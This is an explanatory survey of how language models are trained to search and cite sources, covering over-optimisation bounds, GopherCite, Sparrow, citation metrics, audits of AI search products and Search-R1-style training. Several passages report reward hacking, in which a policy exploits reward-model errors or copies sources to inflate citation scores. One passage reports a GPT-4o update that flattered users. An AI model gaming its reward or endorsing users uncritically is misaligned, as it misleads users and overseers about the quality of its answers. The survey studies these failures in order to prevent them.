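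They left open exactly how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. They model each possible answer's true quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and prove that no method can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting model. K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p measures how far comparisons on some questions carry over to others. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons are the limit, and moving the model further only adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

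WebGPT's reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons (M). Even with p = 1, the most generous value, log(1 + 2pM) is only 10.4 nats. Best-of-64 used 3.2 nats, far below this value, while reinforcement learning used 12, which exceeds it. This agrees with the human judgments, but it is only a rough guide, since real answers don't follow such a simple model and the two methods use nats so differently.

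To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality of answers and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For each, they found the number of attempts, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n produced the best answers. With the smallest reward model, growth in line with √(log M), where M is the number of judgements, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the judgements contained no noise.

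More data brings diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons as WebGPT had would increase the gain by about 11% but require some 24,000 more hours of rating. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this rule with human raters or with full reinforcement learning.

### Attempts to prevent over-optimisation

The KL penalty may protect less against reward hacking than its wide use suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the answers were no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking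 but also restricts what the model can learn.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a more serious theoretical weakness, which is that the protection depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough, a weaker penalty lets the best policy reach a higher true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are more common, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward while their answers are no more useful than the starting model's. A model could do this by giving ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one whose reward is far too high.

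Another remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the optimised model's own answers, train a new reward model on them and continue from there. This directly addresses the gap in WebGPT's comparison data. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add β · d · log k to the final score. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round.

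Best-of-n needs safeguards too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Since these have known answers, the results don't depend on anyone's preferences. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts and then fell. With a more pessimistic selection rule, accuracy kept rising.

Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they have the same problem. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also describes how the quality of these methods' results, as judged by GPT-4, first rises and then falls. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

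Since the score can rise while quality falls, developers can't detect over-optimisation from the score alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. Its metrics had looked good during training, but the update made the model endorse almost anything users told it, including one user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet".

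## How models are trained to cite, and how citations are checked

Raters with no source to check may judge a claim by how convincing it sounds, and a model trained on their ratings then partly learns to sound convincing. A citation gives raters a passage to compare with the claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a short quotation helps more than a link, because people don't have to search a whole page for the relevant sentence.

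People also seem to agree more when they judge whether a source supports a claim than when they judge which of two answers is more useful. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a test in which two annotators checked 100 claims from Google's search summaries against the cited pages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. WebGPT's contractors, who compared whole answers for usefulness, agreed 73% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures use different scales and the annotators in the Google summaries test were graduate students, one of them the study's first author.

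Users can also check a cited answer, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The case for citations is therefore stronger for training, where developers can pay people to read the sources, than for everyday use.

### Three ways to give a source

LaMDA, WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite give their sources in different forms.

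| System | What the reader gets | When the model chooses the source |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | A web address in or after the reply | While correcting a draft |
| WebGPT | An answer with numbered references to quoted passages | While browsing, before writing the answer |
| GopherCite | A claim with one verbatim quotation and the page's title | Immediately after writing the claim |

With LaMDA, the reader has to open the cited page and find the relevant passage. WebGPT can combine several passages in one answer, but it may attach a reference to a sentence that the passage doesn't support. GopherCite pairs each claim with its evidence, so a rater can judge each pair separately. However, it can use only one quotation, which isn't enough for a claim that depends on two sources.

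GopherCite also does less searching than the other two. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged and concentrates on reading the results.

### How GopherCite quotes

GopherCite is a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its output is a single string in which fixed markers separate a claim, a document title and a quotation. In an example about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that includes "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

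The model writes from left to right, so the probability of the output has two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) · P(evidence | answer, question, c),

where c is the text retrieved from the web. The model therefore settles on an answer before it picks a quotation, although it has the retrieved text available for both. This order also makes it possible to give the model a ready-made claim and have it continue with evidence.

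The program guarantees exact quotations by restricting what the model can write inside the quotation markers. If the model has written "their talking Great" and the only word that follows this phrase in the document is "Dane", the program rules out every other continuation. The fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this restriction. Even with it, the model can choose a sentence that has nothing to do with the claim.

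To answer a question, the system retrieves the top pages from Google and generates several candidate answers from each page, using as much of the page as fits in the model's context window. A reward model then scores all the candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score, as in WebGPT's best-of-n method.

### How DeepMind trained GopherCite

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply. An answer is supported if the quotation alone is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

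An answer can pass either test and fail the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but the reply didn't answer the question. In another case, GopherCite gave a plausible answer, an exact date for an event in a poem, but the verse it quoted contained no date.

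DeepMind didn't ask people to write model answers. The training went as follows:

1. Gopher, given a few worked examples in its input, wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters picked out the good ones, which gave a first training set of about 5,000.
2. DeepMind fine-tuned Gopher on answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported. This stage lasted only 60 updates, to keep the model's outputs varied.
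3. Raters also chose between pairs of answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs to predict the preferred answer, and also whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Like the raters, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the page.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the model to raise its reward, with a KL penalty.
5. Raters judged the newest models' answers, and the cycle started again.

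DeepMind ran this cycle four times on questions with short answers and twice on ELI5 questions. Each round gave the reward model new examples of the current model's output, which WebGPT's reward model had largely lacked.

All the training data came from raters who had first agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of test items. This presumably made the data more consistent, but it also meant the reward model learned the researchers' idea of a good answer.

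### How often the quotations supported the answers

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that mostly have short answers, and on 121 from ELI5. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
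| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The last row uses 64 attempts for Natural Questions and 16 for ELI5. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain for Natural Questions.

As with WebGPT, choosing among many attempts improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. Adding reinforcement learning to selection improved the results further on ELI5, but not on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest it didn't help there because it made the model's attempts less varied, and because most of its training questions came from ELI5.

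On Natural Questions, the best version of GopherCite scored close to the 83.5% achieved by the dataset's own answers and passages, which human annotators had selected. Raters preferred GopherCite's answer to the annotators' 49.5% of the time. On ELI5, they preferred its answer to the top Reddit answer only 42.9% of the time. DeepMind had kept only Reddit answers that contained links, and those answers are probably better than average.

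### Declining the least certain questions

GopherCite always produces an answer, but the system shows the user "I don't know" instead if the reward model's score for the best attempt falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the share of questions that the system answers.

When GopherCite answered only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose from 80% to more than 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to more than 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the language model gave its own answer.

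Answering fewer questions raises the success rate but also withholds good answers. With 115 questions and a success rate of 80%, the system gives about 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. If it attempts only 80 questions and succeeds on 90% of them, it gives 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so it withholds 20 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5 because there were more bad answers to avoid. By the same arithmetic, the system withholds about 23 bad answers and 13 good ones.

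Whether declining to answer some questions is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. GopherCite's 90% is higher than the human annotators' 83.5%, but the comparison favours GopherCite because only the annotators' figure covers every question.

### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. They marked only 22.4% as truthful when they judged the same answers without the quotations, using the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Gopher without GopherCite's training scored 31.0%, partly because it more often gave uninformative answers, which can count as truthful on TruthfulQA.

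When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported, although some of their comments showed that they knew the claims weren't literally true.

Better instructions could correct such ratings, but they can't help when no source states the true answer. Few people bother to write that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that must quote something may find nothing to support the true answer. But when asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because several websites debunk the 10% myth. Some other true claims can't be backed by a short quotation. To support "No US President was ever an AI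 researcher", a model would need the occupations of every president.

### How Sparrow decides when to show evidence

GopherCite answers single questions and always quotes a source. In conversation, a model must also handle follow-up questions, and remarks such as "How are you?", which need no source. DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, is based on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and handles both by treating search as part of the dialogue.

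*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes Sparrow, a dialogue model whose transcripts have four kinds of turn: user, agent, search query and search result. The model writes the search query. A program sends it to Google, takes up to 500 characters around the snippet of a result, and adds this text as the next turn. The model then writes the agent's reply. The user sees the retrieved text beside the reply as evidence, so Sparrow has no separate step for choosing a quotation.

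The query can draw on the whole conversation. In one example, a user who had asked about the International Space Station followed up with "What do they do up there?", and Sparrow searched for what astronauts do there.

To decide whether to show evidence, Sparrow writes eight candidate replies. Four use no search. For the other four, it writes two queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply from each result. Two reward models then score the candidates. One predicts which reply a rater would prefer, and the other predicts the probability p that a reply follows each of DeepMind's rules, such as not giving financial advice. The combined score is

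σ(r − r̄) · (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n),

where r is the preference score, r̄ is its average, and n is the number of rules. Suppose a reply with evidence has a preference score one point above average, and one without evidence has an average score. The first factor is then 0.73 for the reply with evidence and 0.50 for the other. If both follow the rules equally well, Sparrow shows the reply with evidence.

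Because the second factor is an average over all the rules, no single rule has much weight. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one (p = 0.05) and follows the rest still gets a factor of 0.88. In the example above, its score would be 0.64, and it would still win.

Raters compared four replies at a time, two with evidence and two without, and Sparrow's preference model learned from their choices when evidence helps. A rater who chose a reply without evidence to "How are you?" also taught the model not to search in such cases. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow generated the user's messages, the agent's replies and the search queries, and the preference model scored both the queries and the replies.

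Sparrow's choice about whether to show evidence matched the raters' view in about 90% of 631 turns. In 7% of turns, it showed no evidence even though a rater had asked for it, but in about half of these cases the rater changed their mind after reading the reply.

DeepMind measured support as it had for GopherCite, using turns that called for a factual answer.

| Version | Gave evidence when raters wanted it | Plausible and supported, when it gave evidence |
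|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, always searches | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted only, best of 8 | 88% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 8 | 91% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 87% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 84% | 78% |

The 78% figure excludes factual turns where Sparrow gave no evidence. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 66% of all factual turns got a plausible reply with supporting evidence from Sparrow, and about 69% did from the fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore did little to raise this share, though it made the model much less likely to break rules when users tried to make it do so.

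In a direct comparison on GopherCite's ELI5 questions, raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's to be both plausible and supported, a difference within the margin of error. GopherCite had scored 67% on the same test set in its own paper, which shows how much these ratings can vary between rounds.

The researchers themselves also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and judged its answers true or mostly true about 80% of the time. Raters had chosen the questions freely and weren't trying to trick it. But evidence didn't always help, because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice that its rules prohibited.

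### Citation recall and precision

Raters judged each GopherCite answer as a whole, with its one quotation. Longer answers contain many statements and citations, and two measures are now standard for evaluating them. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to.

Suppose a model gives this four-sentence answer about Edmund Hillary:

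| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| He and Tenzing Norgay first climbed Everest on 29 May 1953. | An encyclopedia and a newspaper | Both do |
| He was born in July 1919. | An obituary | Yes |
| He was the youngest member of the expedition. | The same obituary | No, it doesn't mention the others' ages |
| He had worked as a beekeeper. | None | – |

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. The beekeeping sentence lowers recall even though it is true, and the false claim about the youngest member lowers both measures.

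A model can raise these scores without becoming more helpful. If it left out the last two sentences, both measures would rise to 100%. Copying sentences from the sources would have the same effect. Developers therefore need to measure separately how useful the answers are.

### Testing whether a source supports a claim

Both measures depend on a clear definition of what it means for a source to support a statement. Rashkin and colleagues proposed one, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A judge first decides whether the statement is understandable in its context, for example whether it is clear who "he" is. If it is, the judge then decides whether one could correctly say "According to this source, …" followed by the statement.

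This wording would catch GopherCite's mistake about Red Bull. The page describes a company slogan about wings, so "According to this page, Red Bull gives you wings" would misreport it. AIS would not catch a false claim that the page presents as true, such as the one WebGPT repeated about making wishes come true by the power of thought.

Human judges are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. Bohnet and colleagues, who compared searching before and after answering, treated human AIS ratings as the standard and used an automatic version during development. Xu and colleagues went further and had a model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, check the claims in thousands of Google's summaries. They tested both stages of the procedure against people:

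- **Splitting a summary into claims.** Of 1,379 claims that the model extracted from 100 summaries, 24 were faulty, or 1.7%. But it missed 273 facts, so its checks covered only about 83% of what the summaries asserted.
- **Comparing each claim with the sources.** The model gave the same verdict as the annotators for 98 of 100 claims. Both mistakes were too generous. Adjusted for how common each verdict was in the full data, its accuracy was 95.6%.

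An error rate of about 4% matters here because unsupported claims are themselves rare. Both of the model's mistakes were among the 40 sampled claims it had marked as supported. If 5% of all claims marked as supported were in fact unsupported, the total share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not the 11% that Xu and colleagues report. Forty claims are too few to settle this, and the sources may have supported the two misjudged claims, only more vaguely than the model's label suggested.

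### Sources the model used and sources added afterwards

A citation can pass all these tests even if the model never relied on the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. A model may instead answer from its parameters and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

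Systems that add citations to a finished draft are unfaithful in this sense by design, but they can still score well on correctness, as they did in the comparison by Saxena and colleagues.

It is unclear whether GopherCite's answers are based on the quotations it cites. The model has the page in its input when it writes a claim, but it chooses the quotation afterwards, and Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer. WebGPT's quotes are more likely to be faithful in this sense, because they are the only web text the model receives when it writes its answer, but it can also draw on knowledge stored in its parameters.

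A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim. Faithfulness matters to a reader who wants to know how the model produced the answer, or whether the answer would change if the source did. Suppose a model cites a current page for a tennis player's age but took the number from memory. The citation is correct today, but after the player's next birthday the model will still give the old age, even though the page has changed.

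*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete record of the search, and points to research that separates the pages a system apparently visited from the pages it cited. The British think tank IPPR counted only links within the text when it studied which news sources AI tools cite, because links at the bottom may not have contributed to the answer (Tobitt, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, 2026).

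### Audits of deployed assistants

The results for GopherCite and Sparrow come from the laboratory that built them. Outside researchers have tested public products, and their figures vary widely, largely because the researchers count different things.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit, used human evaluators to check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. The versions tested are now several generations old.

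In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The test measured how well the tools find a known source, not how often a cited page supports an ordinary answer.

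Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with problems in 76% of its answers, and some assistants invented links or quotations, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish replication.

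The broadcasters compete with these products for an audience, which is a reason for some caution, but they were also well placed to notice errors about their own reporting.

In a smaller test, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of an article for each. He received 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an article, according to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*. Only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary, or 17% of all the addresses. One person judged the answers, which covered only Québec news.

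Xu and colleagues ran a much larger audit of a single product, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States, and 7,583 of the queries produced a summary. They saved the cited pages and used the model described above to check 98,020 claims against them.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
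|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., which one source said only of 2025 |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, where another source says 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, where the sources describe a flyby |
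| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%. Some claims in the "not mentioned" row may have had a source, since the researchers could not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which are among the sites Google cites most.

The figure looks far better than the 48.5% of sentences that lacked full support in 2023, but most of the gap could come from differences in method. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary supported it, and the median summary cited eight pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang checked each sentence only against its own citations. They also judged whole sentences, so one unsupported detail failed a sentence that Xu and colleagues would have split into several claims.

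The same reasoning applies to the EBU's figures, which count whole answers. An average summary in the Google audit contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the rest, only 0.89^13, or 22%, of summaries would have every claim supported. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in certain summaries, so the share of fully supported summaries should be higher. Even so, far more than 11% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim.

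Google's choice of sources explains little of this. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, but that the credibility of sources and the support for claims were largely independent. Better sources alone would therefore not fix the problem, because the model's claims also have to match its sources more closely.

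### Rewarding good citations

Since language models can now judge support fairly well, developers can use their verdicts as a reward during training, with no human rater in the loop. *DEEPRUBRIC* trains an agent that writes long research reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the citation part of its reward as

R_cite = 0.6 · F1 + 0.4 · R_fmt.

F1 combines citation recall and precision into one number, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The reward combines an average of F1 scores with R_fmt, which measures whether the citations have the right structure. For the answer about Hillary, F1 would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6. An average F1 of 0.6 and a perfect format score of 1 would give a reward of 0.76. Correctly formatted citations that support nothing would still give a reward of 0.4.

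The judge's instructions are also lenient. A statement counts as "fully supported" if the source backs most of its information, and as "partially supported" if the source backs more than half. A model trained on this reward could learn to add small unsupported details, because they would rarely lower its reward. AIS is stricter, because "According to this source, …" is false if any part of the statement is missing from the source.

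A separate citation reward may not be necessary. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write reports in which each citation points to a specific passage. Most of its reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question after searching the web. Another model scores each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is

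S = Σ (weight · score) / Σ (positive weights).

Suppose a report fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and has a fault with weight −1. It scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

The rubrics change during training. At each step, a model compares several reports on the same question and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. The system drops criteria on which all the reports score the same, since these don't help separate better reports from worse ones. This lets developers respond to reward hacking. For example, if the model being trained starts copying its sources word for word to raise its citation precision, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

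Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific literature reviews that includes citation recall and precision. Shao and colleagues also used a citation reward, but only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they continued a training run with and without this reward, the two versions performed about equally well, so they concluded that the rubrics produced the improvement. The citation reward may have made little difference because the rubrics already rewarded good evidence.

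Rewards of this kind reflect the judge's mistakes, which models trained by reinforcement learning tend to exploit. *ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids a judge by using citations that researchers have already made. Its 4-billion-parameter model receives a passage from a scientific paper with the citation missing. It has five actions in which to search an academic database, inspect papers and select one. It can select only a paper that it has found, so it can't cite one that doesn't exist. The reward depends only on whether it selects the paper that the original author cited. That makes the reward easy to check and hard to exploit, but the model gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

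## How search agents are trained with rewards for correct answers

If a question has a known answer, a program can compute a reward by comparing the model's reply with that answer. Researchers call this an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. Reinforcement learning then needs no human raters. In principle it needs no demonstrations either, because the model can learn by trial and error which searches lead to correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, showed that outcome rewards work well for problems like mathematics. Within two months, several groups had applied them to search.

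### Search-R1 step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each attempt at a question goes as follows:

1. The model writes some reasoning about the question.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers that indicate a search.
3. The system pauses the model, runs the query and inserts the top three passages into the text.
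4. The model continues from there, with more reasoning and, if necessary, another query.
5. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer between two other markers, or when it reaches the limit on actions.

If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its reproduction of the system. The question is who defined the function of management as POSDCORB, an acronym for seven tasks from planning to budgeting. The model searches for "POSDCORB function of management", receives a passage about the work of Luther Gulick, and answers "Luther Gulick". This matches the stored answer, so the attempt earns a reward of 1, whereas any other answer would have earned 0.

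PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for WebGPT, then makes the model's choices in successful attempts more likely. Search-R1 uses no reward model, and its model starts without any examples of how to search. During the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model mainly learned to leave out filler words. After that it searched more often, and its rewards rose substantially. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month as Search-R1, describes a similar system that also learns without supervised reasoning steps.

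The search engine in these experiments is a trained retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and it stays fixed during training.

### Why training ignores the retrieved text

By the end of an attempt, the text contains both the model's own words and the passages the system inserted. If training treated them alike, it would also change the model in ways unrelated to searching well. A correct answer about POSDCORB would make the model more likely to write the Wikipedia passage itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to write ordinary encyclopedia prose.

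Jin and colleagues therefore give each token a mask I, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a search. Training maximises

Σ I(t) · J(t) / Σ I(t),

where J(t) is PPO's usual objective for token t. If the model wrote 150 tokens and the searches returned 450, only the 150 count. The passages stay in the model's input, so it can still use them for its next query or its answer. With the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of test questions correctly on average, compared with 34.3% without it.

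### How much the training helped

Jin and colleagues tested the models on seven question sets, five of which they had not used for training. The table gives the average share of exact matches, using the better version of each trained system.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Instructions to search while reasoning, no training (Search-o1) | 25.5% | 20.6% |
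| One search before answering, no training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% |

Without training, models given a search tool did worse than models given the results of a single search, so they had something to learn about using the tool. But better searching doesn't account for all of the gain from training, since reinforcement learning without any search also raised scores considerably, partly because the model learns which form of answer the test accepts. The published baselines don't include a model trained to answer from a single search, which would be a fairer comparison. Even after training, the larger model scored only 19.6% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts.

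### What counts as a match

Suppose the question is who climbed Everest with Tenzing Norgay in 1953, and the stored answer is "Edmund Hillary". If the model answers "Sir Edmund Hillary", the two strings differ, and exact match gives a reward of 0.

A more forgiving reward is F1 for word overlap. Two of the model's three words are in the stored answer, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the stored answer appear in the model's, so recall is 1. The reward is

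F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

However, F1 also rewards some wrong answers. "Peter Hillary", the name of Edmund's son, gets 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the stored answer.

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) keeps exact match but stores a list of synonyms for each answer. It covers questions about biomedical research, such as which gene is mutated in childhood retinoblastoma (RB1). Every answer is a single entity. The dataset excludes yes-or-no questions because a random guess would often be right, and training would then reinforce whatever faulty reasoning came before it. Language models wrote nearly 55,000 training questions from paper abstracts, and biologists reviewed samples. The model calls cost about $600.

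### Prompts, rewards and optimisers

Xu and colleagues rebuilt Search-R1 and changed one part at a time. They began with the instructions, which require the model to reason every time it receives new information. When they let the model search or answer without reasoning first, the average score rose from 40.3% to 42.2% for the larger model and from 28.9% to 29.7% for the smaller one.

With the original instructions, training could collapse. The model wrote more and more reasoning markers, often with nothing useful between them, and eventually stopped giving proper answers. In the ten steps before one collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with almost zero in a stable run. The model may have picked up a chance link between markers and rewards, which training then strengthened. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when reasoning was longer,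 but this may be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

Next they compared rewards, using the shorter instructions and the larger model.

| Reward during training | Exact match in tests | F1 in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% |
| F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% |

Training on F1 gave worse results even when the model was tested on F1. The model increasingly gave no answer, although the answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. A missing answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward didn't discourage missing answers. But almost any guess has some chance of earning points, so the model had nothing to gain by not answering. The increase in missing answers therefore looks like a failure of the training process rather than a strategy for earning more reward.

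The penalties prevent it. The reward becomes

R = F1 − 0.1 · [no search] − 0.1 · [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This has a cost that the test scores don't measure. A wrong guess now earns 0 and silence earns −0.1, which is the reverse of the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose to discourage guessing. The other penalty makes the model search even when it already knows the answer.

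Xu and colleagues also compared three training algorithms, this time with exact match as the reward. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, with the formula given earlier for ConvSearch-R1. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest, uses each attempt's reward directly.

| Algorithm | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7% | 1.35 |
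| GRPO | 43.3% | 1.44 |
| PPO | 42.2% | 1.97 |

The three algorithms led to similar accuracy but differed more in how often the models searched. The model trained with PPO searched about twice even on simple questions, though the smaller model settled on exactly one search per question with every algorithm. GRPO was the least stable of the three, and Jin and colleagues had also seen it collapse in long runs.

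Search-R1++ combines the shorter instructions, F1 with penalties, and REINFORCE. It scored 44.2% with the larger model and 33.1% with the smaller one, beating the rebuilt Search-R1 by 3.9 and 4.2 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original system's results, and the larger model's score is only about one point higher than the 43.1% that Jin and colleagues published.

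### Which search earned the reward

Suppose an agent makes four searches, finds the page it needs on the second, and answers correctly. An outcome reward makes all four queries more probable, including the three useless ones. If the agent finds the same page but misreads it and answers incorrectly, training makes the good query less probable along with the rest. Deciding which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the agent takes more steps.

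One solution is to reward a search for the evidence it finds. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from Wikipedia, so they knew which passages each question required. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. Answering it takes three facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. In one attempt, a search returned passages for the first and third facts but not the second, so its coverage was 2/3. A later search earns credit only if it finds required evidence that earlier searches missed.

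Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using this credit. One added a quarter of the final coverage to the reward for the whole attempt. The other applied the credit only to the words of the query that found the evidence, and gave a search negative credit if it added less than the searches at the same point in other attempts.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Average F1 on seven question sets |
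|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 51.3% |
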